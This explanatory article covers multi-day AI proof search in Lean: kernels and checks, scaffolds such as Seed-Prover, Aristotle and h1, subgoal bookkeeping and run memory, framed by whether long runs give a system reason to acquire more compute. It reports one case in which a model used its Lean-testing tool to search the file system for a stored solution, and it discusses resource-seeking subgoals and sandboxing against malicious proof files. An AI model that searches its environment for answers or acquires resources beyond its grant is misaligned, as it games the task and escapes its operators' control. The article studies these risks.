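# Multi-day autonomous proof search and the incentive to acquire compute

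## What a multi-day proof search run is

A proof search run is one continuous attempt by an AI system to prove a mathematical statement, from the first instruction until it stops. Many runs take minutes, but since 2025 some have taken days. In August 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude spent about eleven days writing a computer-checkable version of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to the company's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks.

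These runs interest AI safety researchers because a system pursues one hard goal for a long time, often with nobody watching each step, and may run out of computing power or time before it succeeds. The question of what a system might have reason to do in that situation applies to AI in general. Proof search is a convenient place to study it because the goal is exact and a computer can check whether the system has reached it.

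### Lean and its kernel

The computer check usually happens in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Leonardo de Moura started the project in 2013, and the non-profit Lean FRO now develops it (Lean FRO, 2026). In Lean, mathematicians write both the statement and the argument as code, building on Mathlib, a shared library of more than 267,000 theorems (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*).

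Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programming sense, and a proof as a program of that type. A proof of "if A then B", for instance, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof then means checking that the program has the claimed type. A small part of Lean, the kernel, does this mechanically and accepts or rejects the finished proof.

Hardly anyone writes these programs out in full. Authors write tactics, which are short commands such as `ring`, which proves algebraic identities. Lean then builds the full program, called the proof term, from the tactics. A tactic may contain bugs, and the person or model that chose it may have guessed. Neither matters to the result, because the kernel checks the proof term itself. Freer and Subramanian (2026) say in their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, that Lean suits AI-assisted mathematics because a small trusted kernel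 checks untrusted proof terms.

The kernel is software too, and Lean has had bugs. The remedy is to have several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Lean FRO's list includes the reference kernel in C++, nanoda in Rust and lean4lean in Lean itself.

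### The loop of attempt and error message

A language model by itself only produces text. To make a prover of it, engineers write a scaffold: a program that gives the model the statement, passes the model's answer to Lean, and returns Lean's reply to the model with a request for another try. The statement 1 + 2 = 3 is enough to show how this goes. Suppose the model first answers:

```
theorem eg : 1 + 2 = 3 := by assumption
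```

Here `eg` is the theorem's name, `1 + 2 = 3` is the statement, and whatever follows `by` is the proof. The tactic `assumption` looks for the goal among the facts already in hand. There are no such facts, so Lean reports that the tactic failed and prints the goal still open. The scaffold adds that message to the model's input, and the model tries again:

```
theorem eg : 1 + 2 = 3 := by ring
```

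This time the tactic does the arithmetic, the kernel accepts the proof term, and the loop ends.

Error messages can greatly reduce the number of attempts a prover needs. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a Lean prover from the Chinese company ByteDance, tests this on a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. With rounds of feedback, the system found a proof on a budget equal to between 64 and 256 complete attempts, compared with 8,192 without feedback. A run of several days uses the same loop at a larger scale. The scaffold sends out many attempts in parallel, on intermediate statements as well as the main one, and stores those that succeed.

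### Three checks on a finished file

When a run produces a finished proof, readers still have to check that the file compiles, uses no extra axioms, and states the intended theorem.

Compiling means that Lean processes every line without an error and the kernel accepts every proof. This doesn't guarantee that the theorems are true, because Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof, with only a warning, and lets any author declare new axioms. For example, a file compiles if it declares `axiom cheat : 1 + 2 = 4` and then cites that axiom to prove that 1 + 2 = 4.

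The command `#print axioms` exposes both tricks. It lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by intermediate results, and it also shows any leftover `sorry`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms: the axiom of choice and two technical ones about when propositions are equal and how quotients behave. Any other axiom in the list is an extra assumption that somebody has to justify.

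A person still has to read the theorem's statement and every definition it depends on. A file may call a theorem `riemann` and prove only that 1 + 2 = 3. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the stated claim, but, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes, it cannot confirm that the claim is the famous problem. A definition deep in the file can also change the meaning of a statement that looks right. Software makes this check practical for long proofs. A person approves a short reference file containing only the statement and its definitions, and a tool such as Comparator confirms that the long file proves exactly that statement. In the *Zulip Chat Archive*, a record of discussions among Lean users, a changed theorem statement and extra axioms appear as the standard objections to a doubtful proof.

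The largest public test of these checks is the Riemann hypothesis proof, which has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all the files, replayed them through the kernel, and found only the three standard axioms. The statement matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. Sutherland also ran independent checkers. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over three.

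Six weeks of search to half an hour of checking is an extreme ratio, and it explains why operators can leave a prover alone for days. They can verify the mathematics without trusting anything the prover did along the way. But the checks cover only the file. A proof could pass all three whether or not the run kept to its budget, and the Lean code would not show which.

### Three measures of length

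The length of such a run can be measured in at least three ways, and reports mix them up. TechRadar's *'Essentially no human intervention'* announced that a Chinese AI had solved a twelve-year-old problem in algebra "in just 80 hours". In that system, which belongs to a team led from Peking University, Rethlas looks for a proof in ordinary mathematical language and Archon translates the proof into Lean. Ju and colleagues report that Rethlas found its proof in about 45 minutes. The 80 hours are Archon's "agent runtime" for the translation, within a project that lasted a week.

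Wall-clock time is the time elapsed between the start and end of a run. Total compute is all the computation the run uses, measured in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), chip-hours or money. The longest unattended stretch is the longest time between two consecutive human inputs that affected the run's course. A run can be long by one measure and short by another. Adding parallel workers raises total compute but may reduce wall-clock time, and a project that lasts many weeks may never go an afternoon without a human decision.

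A run that Anthropic described in August 2026 makes a good worked example. A member of staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed, but it led to a better result on a related question about the zeta function, the function whose zeros the hypothesis concerns. In the second of two sessions Claude coordinated about 60 subagents, separate model instances that each took part of the work, for a day and a half. If all 60 had worked the whole time, the session would have consumed

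60 subagents × 36 hours = 2,160 agent-hours,

which is 90 days of work for a single agent. On the clock it was still a day and a half.

The figure of 2,160 agent-hours is an upper bound, and probably well above the true number. Anthropic reports 31 million output tokens for the two sessions combined. Over 2,160 agent-hours, that is about four tokens per second for each subagent, far slower than such models normally write. If the token count includes the subagents, many of them must have spent their time waiting for scripts to finish or been active for only part of the session. Agent-hours are therefore a rough measure of compute, and token counts are better when a developer publishes them.

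The unattended stretch is the hardest of the three to determine. During Claude's session, the staff member, who is not a mathematician, mostly sent messages like "keep going". Anthropic thinks these messages helped Claude get past its early scepticism about whether it could make progress. If so, they affected the run, and the longest unattended stretch was shorter than the session by an unknown amount.

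The clock time for the Riemann hypothesis project comes from a timeline reported in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). The timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November 2026, and Alpöge says Claude compiled it. Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing infrastructure he used, as *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on the personal blog Grey Enlightenment, points out. The clock times for Seed-Prover come from ByteDance Seed (2025), the team that entered it in that year's olympiad.

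| Case | Wall-clock time | Total compute | Longest unattended stretch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover, 2025 olympiad | Three days each for Problems 3 and 4; four extra days for Problem 1 after the contest | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | ByteDance Seed |
| Rethlas and Archon, algebra problem | About 45 minutes to find the proof; one week for the Lean version | About 80 hours of agent runtime for the Lean version, on three $200-a-month subscriptions | About 45 minutes for the search; during the Lean work people only fetched paywalled papers | Ju and colleagues |
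| Claude's zeta-function run | A day and a half for the second session | 31 million output tokens over both sessions | Not given in the announcement; a staff member sent encouragement | Anthropic |
| Riemann hypothesis project | About six weeks | Not disclosed | Alpöge steered the work | Freedom Bunker, Grey Enlightenment |

Total compute determines when a budget runs out. The time a run goes unattended limits how soon a person could notice that something had gone wrong, but there is no figure for this time in three of the four cases.

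### Sealed provers and agents with tools

A system's options in a shortage of compute depend on what its scaffold connects it to. A sealed prover can only submit text to a checker and read the reply. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, looked like this to users when it first became public. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a mathematician who used it recalls that it took a statement already in Lean and tried to fill in the missing proof. Seed-Prover is similar. Chen and colleagues describe an interface to Lean with three core operations, which set up a proof state, run a tactic and verify a complete proof. The operator can cap Lean's memory use, and the interface shuts down any process that exceeds the cap. None of the three operations would let the model start a program elsewhere or reach another machine.

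Lean files are programs that can run code while Lean compiles them, so a prover that only submits text is sealed off only if the checker is isolated too. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), when the Lean and Mathlib communities verified the Riemann hypothesis proof, they ran their checks on an inert export of it, which kept the checkers away from any malicious code in the source files. Comparator runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains the effects of any code a file runs.

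An agent with tools is a different kind of system, even if it uses the same model. Archon has a terminal, web search and files in which it keeps notes between sessions. It can also call other AI models when it gets stuck, so it already decides, within limits its operators set, when to use more compute. In the zeta-function session, Claude's subagents ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts, and Claude later had subagents download 54 papers to check that the result was new. With this kind of access, starting another process is an ordinary part of the work. The operator's permissions and instructions, not the mathematics, determine whether another process is authorized.

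In two of the documented runs, the system lacked something it needed and people supplied it. Seed-Prover had not completed a proof of Problem 1 by the contest deadline, and ByteDance's team let the search run for four more days. Archon could not get past the paywalls on some papers it needed, so a person downloaded the files and put them in its directory. The added time helped Seed-Prover finish, as the papers did for Archon, and this help would have been just as useful if the systems had obtained it themselves.

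The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of that idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts. Real runs are very far from this, but they have grown from hours to days, and more of them now have a shell and a network connection. Does a longer search change the system's incentive to acquire compute?

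## How a run keeps track of subgoals

In a run lasting several days, a prover uses most of its compute on subgoals, the intermediate statements that may help prove the main theorem. What the system has reason to do at a given time therefore usually depends on its current subgoal. A single run can have thousands of subgoals, so the scaffold needs to keep a record of them.

Subgoal bookkeeping records the status of every statement and which statements depend on which others. A statement is open while the run may still use compute on it, proved once Lean's kernel has accepted a proof, and refuted once the kernel has accepted a proof of its negation. It is abandoned if the run gives up on it without proving or refuting it.

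An abandoned lemma may still be true. A thousand failed attempts show only that this prover did not find a proof with that much compute. A larger budget might be enough to prove the lemma, unlike a refuted lemma, which is false and can't be proved with any amount of compute.

### An unfinished proof in Lean

Lean's placeholder `sorry` makes part of this record visible in the proof file. Here is a small example in the lemma-by-lemma style of *Seed-Prover*, with one of its two lemmas still open:

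```
lemma first_step : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  ring

lemma second_step : 4 + 3 = 7 := by
  sorry

theorem total : 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 := by
  linarith [first_step, second_step]
```

The tactic `ring` proves the first lemma, `sorry` marks the second as open, and the last line derives the theorem from both. Lean accepts the file, which confirms that the theorem follows from the two lemmas even though the second is still unproved. The prover can then work on open lemmas separately and in any order.

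Many earlier provers wrote the whole proof as one block, so an error in the middle could invalidate all of it. When a proof is split into separate lemmas, those that compile remain usable even if the attempt fails. Seed-Prover keeps a lemma pool for each difficult problem that stores each lemma's name, statement, full proof, difficulty and dependencies. In later attempts, it can look up lemmas relevant to the current step or retrieve the hardest ones.

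### Seed-Prover's three settings

How much bookkeeping Seed-Prover does depends on which of three settings its operators choose. They call them light, medium and heavy.

In the light setting, the model works on one statement and makes 8 to 16 independent attempts to prove it. When an attempt fails, the model receives Lean's error messages and its own summary of what it tried, then revises the proof. Each attempt has a limit of 8 to 16 revisions, which can be anything from a Lean syntax repair to a completely new approach. The whole process takes one or two hours.

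The medium setting adds a second loop inside the first. The outer loop works on the main statement as in the light setting. Sometimes it writes a lemma that it cannot prove, and then the inner loop takes up that lemma as a problem of its own, with eight attempts and up to eight refinements of each. That allows

8 attempts × 8 refinements = 64 proof texts

for every hard lemma. If the inner loop proves even one of them, the scaffold adds the result to the outer loop's prompt and the outer loop carries on from there. ByteDance Seed puts the running time at hours to days, so a run can last for days even without the heavy setting.

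The medium setting helps more when the model has a workable plan and is stuck on the details than when it has no plan. The heavy setting therefore starts with conjectures about what might be true. A proposer, which is the same model trained for a different task, reads the problem and writes 10 to 50 conjectures at a time. For a problem about an unknown function, for example, it may guess that the function is injective, monotonic, or periodic. It can make these guesses without any idea of how to solve the problem. By default the system collects 5,000 conjectures, which takes 100 to 500 calls to the proposer.

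ByteDance Seed (2025), in the PDF of its olympiad announcement, describes two pools. The conjecture pool contains the problem itself along with the guesses, and the lemma pool starts empty. The run then goes as follows:

1. Seed-Prover takes each conjecture and tries to prove or disprove it, using the light setting.
2. When it proves a conjecture, the scaffold moves it to the lemma pool, where later attempts can cite it.
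3. The proposer reads the lemmas proved so far and adds new conjectures, especially ones that might help with statements that have turned out to be hard.
4. After some days, when the lemma pool holds several thousand facts, the scaffold ranks them and passes the best few hundred to the medium setting for an attempt at the main problem.

The compute adds up quickly. The light setting allows 64 to 256 proof texts for one statement, so the initial pool alone could use

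5,000 conjectures × 64 to 256 texts = 320,000 to 1,280,000 texts.

The true number is lower, since the prover stops as soon as it settles a conjecture, and many are easy.

The scaffold ranks lemmas by proof length, proof rate (the share of attempts that succeed), and relevance to the problem as judged by a language model. It discards unrelated lemmas and those with short proofs. A low proof rate raises a lemma's rank, because *Seed-Prover* found that lemmas the system rarely proves are often crucial to the final proof. A run on a smaller budget is also most likely to miss these lemmas.

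| Setting | What the run works on | Budget | Running time | Olympiad problems proved, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | The main statement | 8–16 attempts, each refined up to 8–16 times | 1–2 hours | None |
| Medium | The main statement and the hard lemmas from failed attempts | As light, plus 8 × 8 for each hard lemma | Hours to days | Problem 5 |
| Heavy | 5,000 or more conjectures, then the main statement | Light for each conjecture, then medium | Days | Problems 3 and 4; Problem 1 after the deadline |

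### A small example with four conjectures

A toy problem shows how statements move between the pools. Suppose the main theorem, T, is that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n, and the proposer makes four conjectures:

- A: 2 divides n³ − n.
- B: 3 divides n³ − n.
- C: 4 divides n³ − n.
- D: replacing n by −n changes only the sign of n³ − n.

In the first round the prover proves A, since n³ − n is the product of the consecutive integers n − 1, n and n + 1, and at least one of them is even. It proves D in one line, with `ring`. It refutes C, because n = 2 gives 6, which is not a multiple of 4. Its attempts at B fail, perhaps because it keeps citing a Mathlib theorem under the wrong name, and without B it does not prove T either.

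In the second round, the prover proves B by checking the cases where n leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. Before the third round, the scaffold ranks the lemmas and drops D, because a lemma with such a short proof isn't worth including in the prompt. The prover then derives T from A and B, since a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6.

| After | Conjecture pool | Lemma pool | Refuted |
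|---|---|---|---|
| Start | T, A, B, C, D | Empty | None |
| Round 1 | T, B | A, D | C |
| Round 2 | T | A, B, D | C |
| Round 3 | Empty | A, B, D, T | C |

The refutation saves compute, because if the record had only marked C as "not proved yet", the run could have gone on trying it in every round. The finished Lean file needs only A, B and T, and it has no trace of C, D or the failed attempts at B. After a real run in the heavy setting, most of what the system spent its time on is likewise missing from the final proof.

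### Four problems or five

ByteDance's reports give two different scores for the 2025 olympiad, and both are correct. During the three-day official attempt, Seed-Prover fully solved four of the six problems and part of a fifth. The organisers certified 30 points out of 42, a silver-medal score, with 2, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 0 points for the six problems.

The two points were for Problem 1, where the system had found the right construction but had not proved that it was right. It found the complete proof, which is 4,000 lines long, during the four extra days of search. *Seed-Prover* counts this problem among the five in its abstract, which states that the systems "fully prove 5 out of 6 problems". The paper's results table lists four out of six in the contest and five out of six afterwards.

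Problem 2, one of the four, was a geometry problem that a separate program, Seed-Geometry, solved in two seconds without any of the methods above. ByteDance ran the medium and heavy settings in parallel on the other problems. The medium setting solved Problem 5 within a day, while Problems 3 and 4 needed the heavy setting. The pools thus led to proofs of three problems, counting the late one. The contest doesn't show how much the pools contributed, because ByteDance did not report what the same compute would have achieved if spent entirely on direct attempts.

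### Seed-Prover 1.5 and the tree of lemmas

In December 2025 ByteDance replaced most of this design. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a plan and breaks it into parts, instead of starting with thousands of guesses as the heavy setting did.

The scaffold uses three models. The first writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language. The second, the sketch model, turns that proof into a Lean file in which the main theorem follows from several lemmas, each with `sorry` in place of its proof. The third, the agentic prover, tries to prove the lemmas one at a time. It can submit the lemma to Lean, search Mathlib for useful theorems and run Python scripts, using up to 28 tool calls per attempt. When Lean accepts a lemma, the scaffold stores it so that the prover does not have to write it out again.

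Each lemma gets a budget of 3 × 3, far less than the 8 × 8 of the old medium setting, and the prover may prove the lemma or disprove it. What happens next depends on the result:

- If the prover succeeds, the lemma is done.
- If it disproves the lemma, the sketch was wrong, and the sketch model revises it.
- If it does neither, the system treats the lemma as a new main theorem: it writes an ordinary proof of it, turns that into a sketch, and gets a set of smaller lemmas.

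The result is a tree with the main theorem at the top. The run succeeds when every lemma at the bottom has a proof. It stops at a maximum depth, which was four levels on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American university contest. A run that reached this limit restarted once with all the lemmas proved so far in the prompt, which allowed a total depth of eight levels.

Breaking a theorem into lemmas only helps if the lemmas are true and easier than the theorem, and the sketch model's training rewards both. A sketch earns a reward only if Lean accepts its structure, it has at least three lemmas, and a language model rates it highly on criteria such as whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem. A single false lemma is enough for the sketch to be rejected. This is stricter than it sounds, because a lemma can be true on paper but false in Lean, where 1/0 equals 0, and 2 − 3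 equals 0 if both are natural numbers.

The new system proved the same five olympiad problems, the slowest (Problem 1) in 16.5 hours. Problems 3 and 4 took five and eight hours, down from three days each. Part of the speedup came from running more of the search in parallel, and *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that the compute used was about the same as in the old medium setting. On PutnamBench, the system solved 580 of 660 problems, most in the first few hours and the last in the 53rd hour.

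This is partly because the prover at the centre of the tree of lemmas had improved. Without sketches or recursion, the agentic prover solved 359 of the 660 problems, more than the 331 that the old system solved in its medium setting. The full workflow solved another 221, but it used much more compute, about 10 days on a single Nvidia H20 chip per problem. ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025), a post announcing the system, gives about 0.4 chip-days for the prover alone. With about 25 times as much compute, the prover alone would have solved more than 359 problems, but ByteDance's figures don't show how many more.

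### Aristotle's search, one tactic at a time

Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, also proved five of the six olympiad problems in Lean in 2025. It keeps track of smaller units than Seed-Prover, which writes a whole proof or lemma and then corrects it. Aristotle searches for a proof one step at a time, as a chess program searches for a move, and combines this search with an outer loop that plans lemmas in ordinary language (Achim, Best and colleagues, *Aristotle*, 2025).

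In the inner search, a position is a Lean state, which consists of a goal to prove and the facts available for proving it. A move is a tactic or a short sequence of tactics. Some moves split a goal into several, as when a proof by cases leaves one goal for each case. The run therefore records a goal as proved if any move tried on it succeeds, and a move as successful only if all the goals it leaves are proved.

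A large language model, with over 200 billion parameters in the version that tackled the olympiad, suggests moves and estimates how promising each position is. The search then has to decide where to spend the next bit of compute. Aristotle uses a variant of a formula called PUCT, which in its standard form gives each move the score

value + c × prior × √N / (1 + n).

Here value is the average estimate of the positions the move has led to, prior is how likely the model is to suggest the move, N is the number of visits to the goal, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. Suppose N = 100 and c = 1. A move with value 0.50 and prior 0.6 that has been tried 80 times scores 0.50 + 6/81 ≈ 0.57. A second move with value 0.45 and prior 0.4 that has been tried only 20 times scores 0.45 + 4/21 ≈ 0.64. The search tries the second move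 next because it has been tried less often, even though its average value so far is slightly lower.

When a move leaves several goals, Aristotle tries the hardest first, because this saves time on moves that fail. For example, a move might leave two goals that each take an hour to try, one with a 90% chance of being proved and the other with a 20% chance. If the prover starts with the easy goal, it will usually go on to the hard one, so the expected time is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 hours. If it starts with the hard goal, it will usually fail and can drop the move without trying the easy one, so the expected time is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 hours. The chance of proving both is 18% in either order.

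Different sequences of tactics often lead to the same goal with the same facts. Aristotle merges these positions, so that work on one counts for all. This turns the search tree into a graph, and the method is called Monte Carlo Graph Search. The search can also use part of its budget to try to prove the negation of a goal. If it succeeds, the goal cannot be proved, and every move that relies on it fails.

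Refutation was also useful outside the contest. Harmonic gave Aristotle exercises from Terence Tao's Lean textbook on real analysis, and it found four that were false as written. One exercise was to prove that 3 is not an isolated point of the set consisting of the interval from 1 to 2 and the number 3. But 3 is isolated, since no other point of the set lies within 1/2 of it, and Aristotle proved this.

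The outer loop supplies the lemmas. A language model writes an informal proof, rewrites it as a series of lemmas with very short proofs, and translates the lemma statements into Lean. The model then uses Lean's error messages to make corrections. The inner search tries to prove the lemmas first, then the main theorem.

If the theorem is still open at the end, the scaffold marks each lemma as proved or unproved and prompts the model for a new list that keeps the proved lemmas and adds others. It also prompts the model to consider whether the strategy is wrong, or is right but has steps too large for the search. The model can't tell which from the marks alone, because an unproved lemma looks the same in both cases unless the search has proved its negation.

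Harmonic added a less common kind of record, called test-time training. Between rounds, it retrained the model on the searches the model had just done for the problem. Before the olympiad, this let Aristotle solve problems that the model without this retraining had failed to solve with the same search budget. A person can read a lemma pool but can't look up what the model learned from test-time training, because that is stored in its weights.

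### Whether stronger models still need the scaffold

ByteDance and Harmonic both built the bookkeeping into the scaffold, but neither compared its scaffold with a simple loop given the same model and compute. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for several other systems in *h1*, a paper mostly from Meta's AI research lab. They had in mind the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods that use more computation tend eventually to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field.

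The h1 scaffold does not itself track subgoals or divide the problem into lemmas. The model edits a Lean file, and after each edit it sees the errors and the goals still open. It can also search Mathlib and test fragments of code. When it submits the file or runs out of turns, a separate program checks the proof. If the check fails, a second model call summarizes what happened and the first model continues from there. This repeats until the proof passes or the money runs out.

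With the same models, this loop did about as well as the elaborate systems, and often more cheaply:

- Goedel-Architect draws up a graph of lemmas and assigns a separate agent to each. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash it solved 597 of the 672 problems in the current PutnamBench, after four runs and with informal proofs as a starting point. h1 solved 598 in one run with the same model, at an estimated $1.08 per problem against $1.47.
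- Numina-Lean-Agent solved eleven of the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam contest with a general workflow. For the last one its developers had a coordinator hand out parts of the proof to subagents, on a budget of $1,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one of the models in that system, solved the same problem alone in h1 for $81.52.
- AlphaProof Nexus, from Google DeepMind, evolves a population of proof sketches. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, its full version had a 76% success rate at a mean cost of $317 per success. h1 reached 82.5% at $121.

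Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with a specialized system on 707 problems. The specialized system solved only two that h1 did not. One was Erdős problem 125, where all sixteen of h1's attempts ended because Lean took too long. The other was a theorem in algebra, which h1 did prove when it ran on a newer model.

This is good evidence that strong models no longer need a problem divided up for them if it fits in one file. It applies less directly to Seed-Prover and Aristotle, which run on models that their developers trained for the purpose. The paper could only compare its results with their published scores. On FATE-X, a set of 100 very hard algebra problems, h1 solved 90 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 33, but they used different models, so the gap is weak evidence about how best to track subgoals. The paper also notes that it couldn't measure how much the models had seen of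 the benchmarks in training. Such exposure could make a simple loop look better than it is.

Scaffolds still matter in the paper's results. Like h1, AxProverBase is a simple loop, but it makes the model rewrite the whole proof in each round. On 100 Putnam problems, with the same model and a limit of $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 and h1 solved 69. Also, h1 works on a single file. A project the size of Fermat's Last Theorem needs many files, many agents that share results, and some way to track which files depend on which. Moalla and colleagues leave open what a simple loop would look like at that scale.

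h1 still uses subgoals. Its prompt advises the model to break a complex problem into lemmas, mark the gaps with `sorry` and prove the pieces. The model now chooses the subgoals itself and writes part of the record in its own words. h1's longest successful attempt took 95 hours, and one proof came to 7,124 lines.

### Mathematical subgoals and subgoals about resources

Every entry in Seed-Prover's pools and every goal in Aristotle's search is a mathematical statement, and none of them concerns the computer that runs the search. A system that acquires compute as a means to a proof would need a subgoal such as "get another machine" or "make the run last until Friday".

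Aristotle plans the way a chess program does, by estimating which moves from a position are promising. Its positions are Lean states and its moves are tactics, and no series of tactics leads to a position in which the search has more memory or another day to run. Breaking down a lemma in Seed-Prover likewise produces more lemmas. One could write a Lean statement about a number called `hoursLeft`, but proving it would not change the run's actual deadline.

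A subgoal about resources is to get something that changes the conditions of the search, such as more time, more memory, another machine, or access to a document. Unlike a lemma, it can never be a step in the finished proof. It is useful only because it makes finding the proof more likely. Obtaining the paywalled papers that Archon needed is a mild example.

In Seed-Prover, the scaffold allocates compute to each lemma by fixed rules, such as the 8 × 8 budget. ByteDance's team, not the system, decided to continue with Problem 1 after the olympiad's deadline. Aristotle leaves more of the allocation to the model, which sets how long it thinks before each tactic. This divides up compute that the operator has already granted, but does not obtain more.

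A search can use more and more machines even if none of its subgoals are about resources. Aristotle's Lean processes run on a cloud service, and Harmonic can add or remove machines as demand changes. If a hard problem leads to more search, the system may end up with more machines because of how Harmonic set up the service. So a rise in compute use is not, on its own, a sign that a system has been trying to get more.

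A loop like h1 separates mathematical subgoals from subgoals about the machine less strictly, because its model keeps notes in ordinary language, which can express "look for the answer on this computer" as easily as "prove this for odd n". Among other failures, Moalla and colleagues observed a model using its tool for testing Lean code to access the file system and search for a stored solution. That subgoal was about the machine, though its aim was to get information rather than compute. The researchers responded by adding to the prompt that the environment contains no solutions and that searching for them is a waste of effort.

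Free text also makes the statuses less reliable. In Seed-Prover's pools, a conjecture counts as proved only if Lean has accepted a proof. In h1, the summary between rounds sometimes stated the model's beliefs as facts. For example, if the summary said the theorem was false, the model could stop trying to prove it in later rounds, although nothing had refuted it. The detailed prompt now requires the summary to attribute such claims to the model and to state as fact only what is in the file or in the checker's reply.

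The same prompt tells the model that its compute is "effectively unlimited", although a cost cap will end the run. Moalla and colleagues included this claim to stop the model from giving up on problems it knows are unsolved. As a side effect, a model that believes the prompt has no reason to plan for a shortage of compute.

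## How a run remembers what it has tried

A language model works from its weights, the numbers set during training, and its context window, the text it can process at once. During a run, the context window fills up with instructions, the model's own output and Lean's replies. Its size is fixed, and a run of several days produces far more text than fits. For a later part of the run to use an earlier result, someone or something has to save it in persistent memory, outside the context window.

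### When the context fills up

In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) report that their agents wrote 108 million tokens and read 28.6 billion on one large project between February and June 2026. The output alone would fill a million-token context window 108 times. The agents read about 265 tokens for every token they wrote, largely because each new call to a model sends it the conversation so far. A long context therefore makes every call more expensive, even before the window is full.

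One remedy is to clear the context and start a new session. The prover can then read the Lean files but has no record of why earlier attempts failed, unless it wrote one in an earlier session. In the toy example with n³ − n, the prover kept failing at lemma B because it cited a Mathlib theorem under the wrong name. With its context cleared, it would see only that B is unproved and might well try the same name again.

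The other remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. In Lu and colleagues' system, the orchestrator, which assigns work to the other agents, keeps its task list and a list of the subagents still running. It can also look up the reports of finished subagents. Everything else in the older conversation survives only if the summary includes it. Unfinished tasks therefore carry over automatically, but conditions that a person attached to them halfway through the conversation may not. OpenAI has found that models forget instructions over long runs.

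Losing context can also help. While developing Archon, Ju and colleagues noticed that it became less persistent in long sessions on difficult lemmas, as its context filled with failed attempts and its own pessimistic remarks. They split the work between a Plan Agent, which starts with a fresh context, and a Lean Agent, which gets a narrow task. This mostly stopped the stalling, but on larger projects the agents lost track of what they had tried and returned to the same dead ends. These observations come from development, not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that a run's memory should record which approaches failed without keeping the full attempts and the pessimistic remarks.

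### Text, checked files and weights

A run can keep its memory in text, in checked files or in the model's weights.

Text is the most flexible way for a run to record what it has tried. A transcript keeps everything but is long, while a summary is short but may leave out something that matters later. A design memo plans one piece of work, listing the statements to prove and the library results to use. Any of these can record a failed approach or a hunch, and any of them can be wrong.

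Checked files contain lemmas that Lean's kernel has accepted, as in Seed-Prover's lemma pool. A later session can cite such a lemma regardless of which model proved it or how. But these files leave out failed approaches, so a run that kept only checked files would lose the record of most of what it had tried.

A run stores memory in the model's weights if it trains the model while it works. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described by its developers in *Nature* in 2025, did this with reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they led to success. During the run, AlphaProof practised on variants of the target problem. For the theorem that 6 divides n³ − n, variants might be the same claim for even n only, or the claim that 30 divides n⁵ − n. The model can learn from proving these even while all its attempts at the target fail. AlphaProof reached a silver-medal score at the 2024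 International Mathematical Olympiad. Aristotle, which reached gold-medal level a year later, used its own searches for test-time training instead of variants.

Memory stored in the model's weights takes up no room in the context, and the model doesn't have to look it up, but nobody can delete individual items from it.

| Where memory is | What it can keep | What a later session has to trust | How a person can remove an item |
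|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Failed approaches, plans, reasons, guesses | The judgement of whoever wrote it | Delete the passage |
| Checked files | Proved and refuted statements, and gaps marked `sorry` | That the statements are the intended ones | Delete the lemma and repair every proof that cites it |
| Weights | Whatever the training strengthened | All of it | Restore the earlier weights, which also removes everything else learned |

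### Short notes and full histories

Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, compared several kinds of text memory in the same prover. The prover was AxProverBase, the simple loop that did worse than h1 in the comparison by Moalla and colleagues. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random problems from PutnamBench, and varied what the model could see of its earlier attempts:

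- **Nothing.** Each proof is an independent try, with no feedback.
- **The last attempt.** The model sees its previous reasoning, its code and Lean's errors.
- **A history.** The model also sees the five attempts before that, in full.
- **Notes.** After every failure, a separate model call rewrites a short page of lessons. The prover sees this page and the last attempt.

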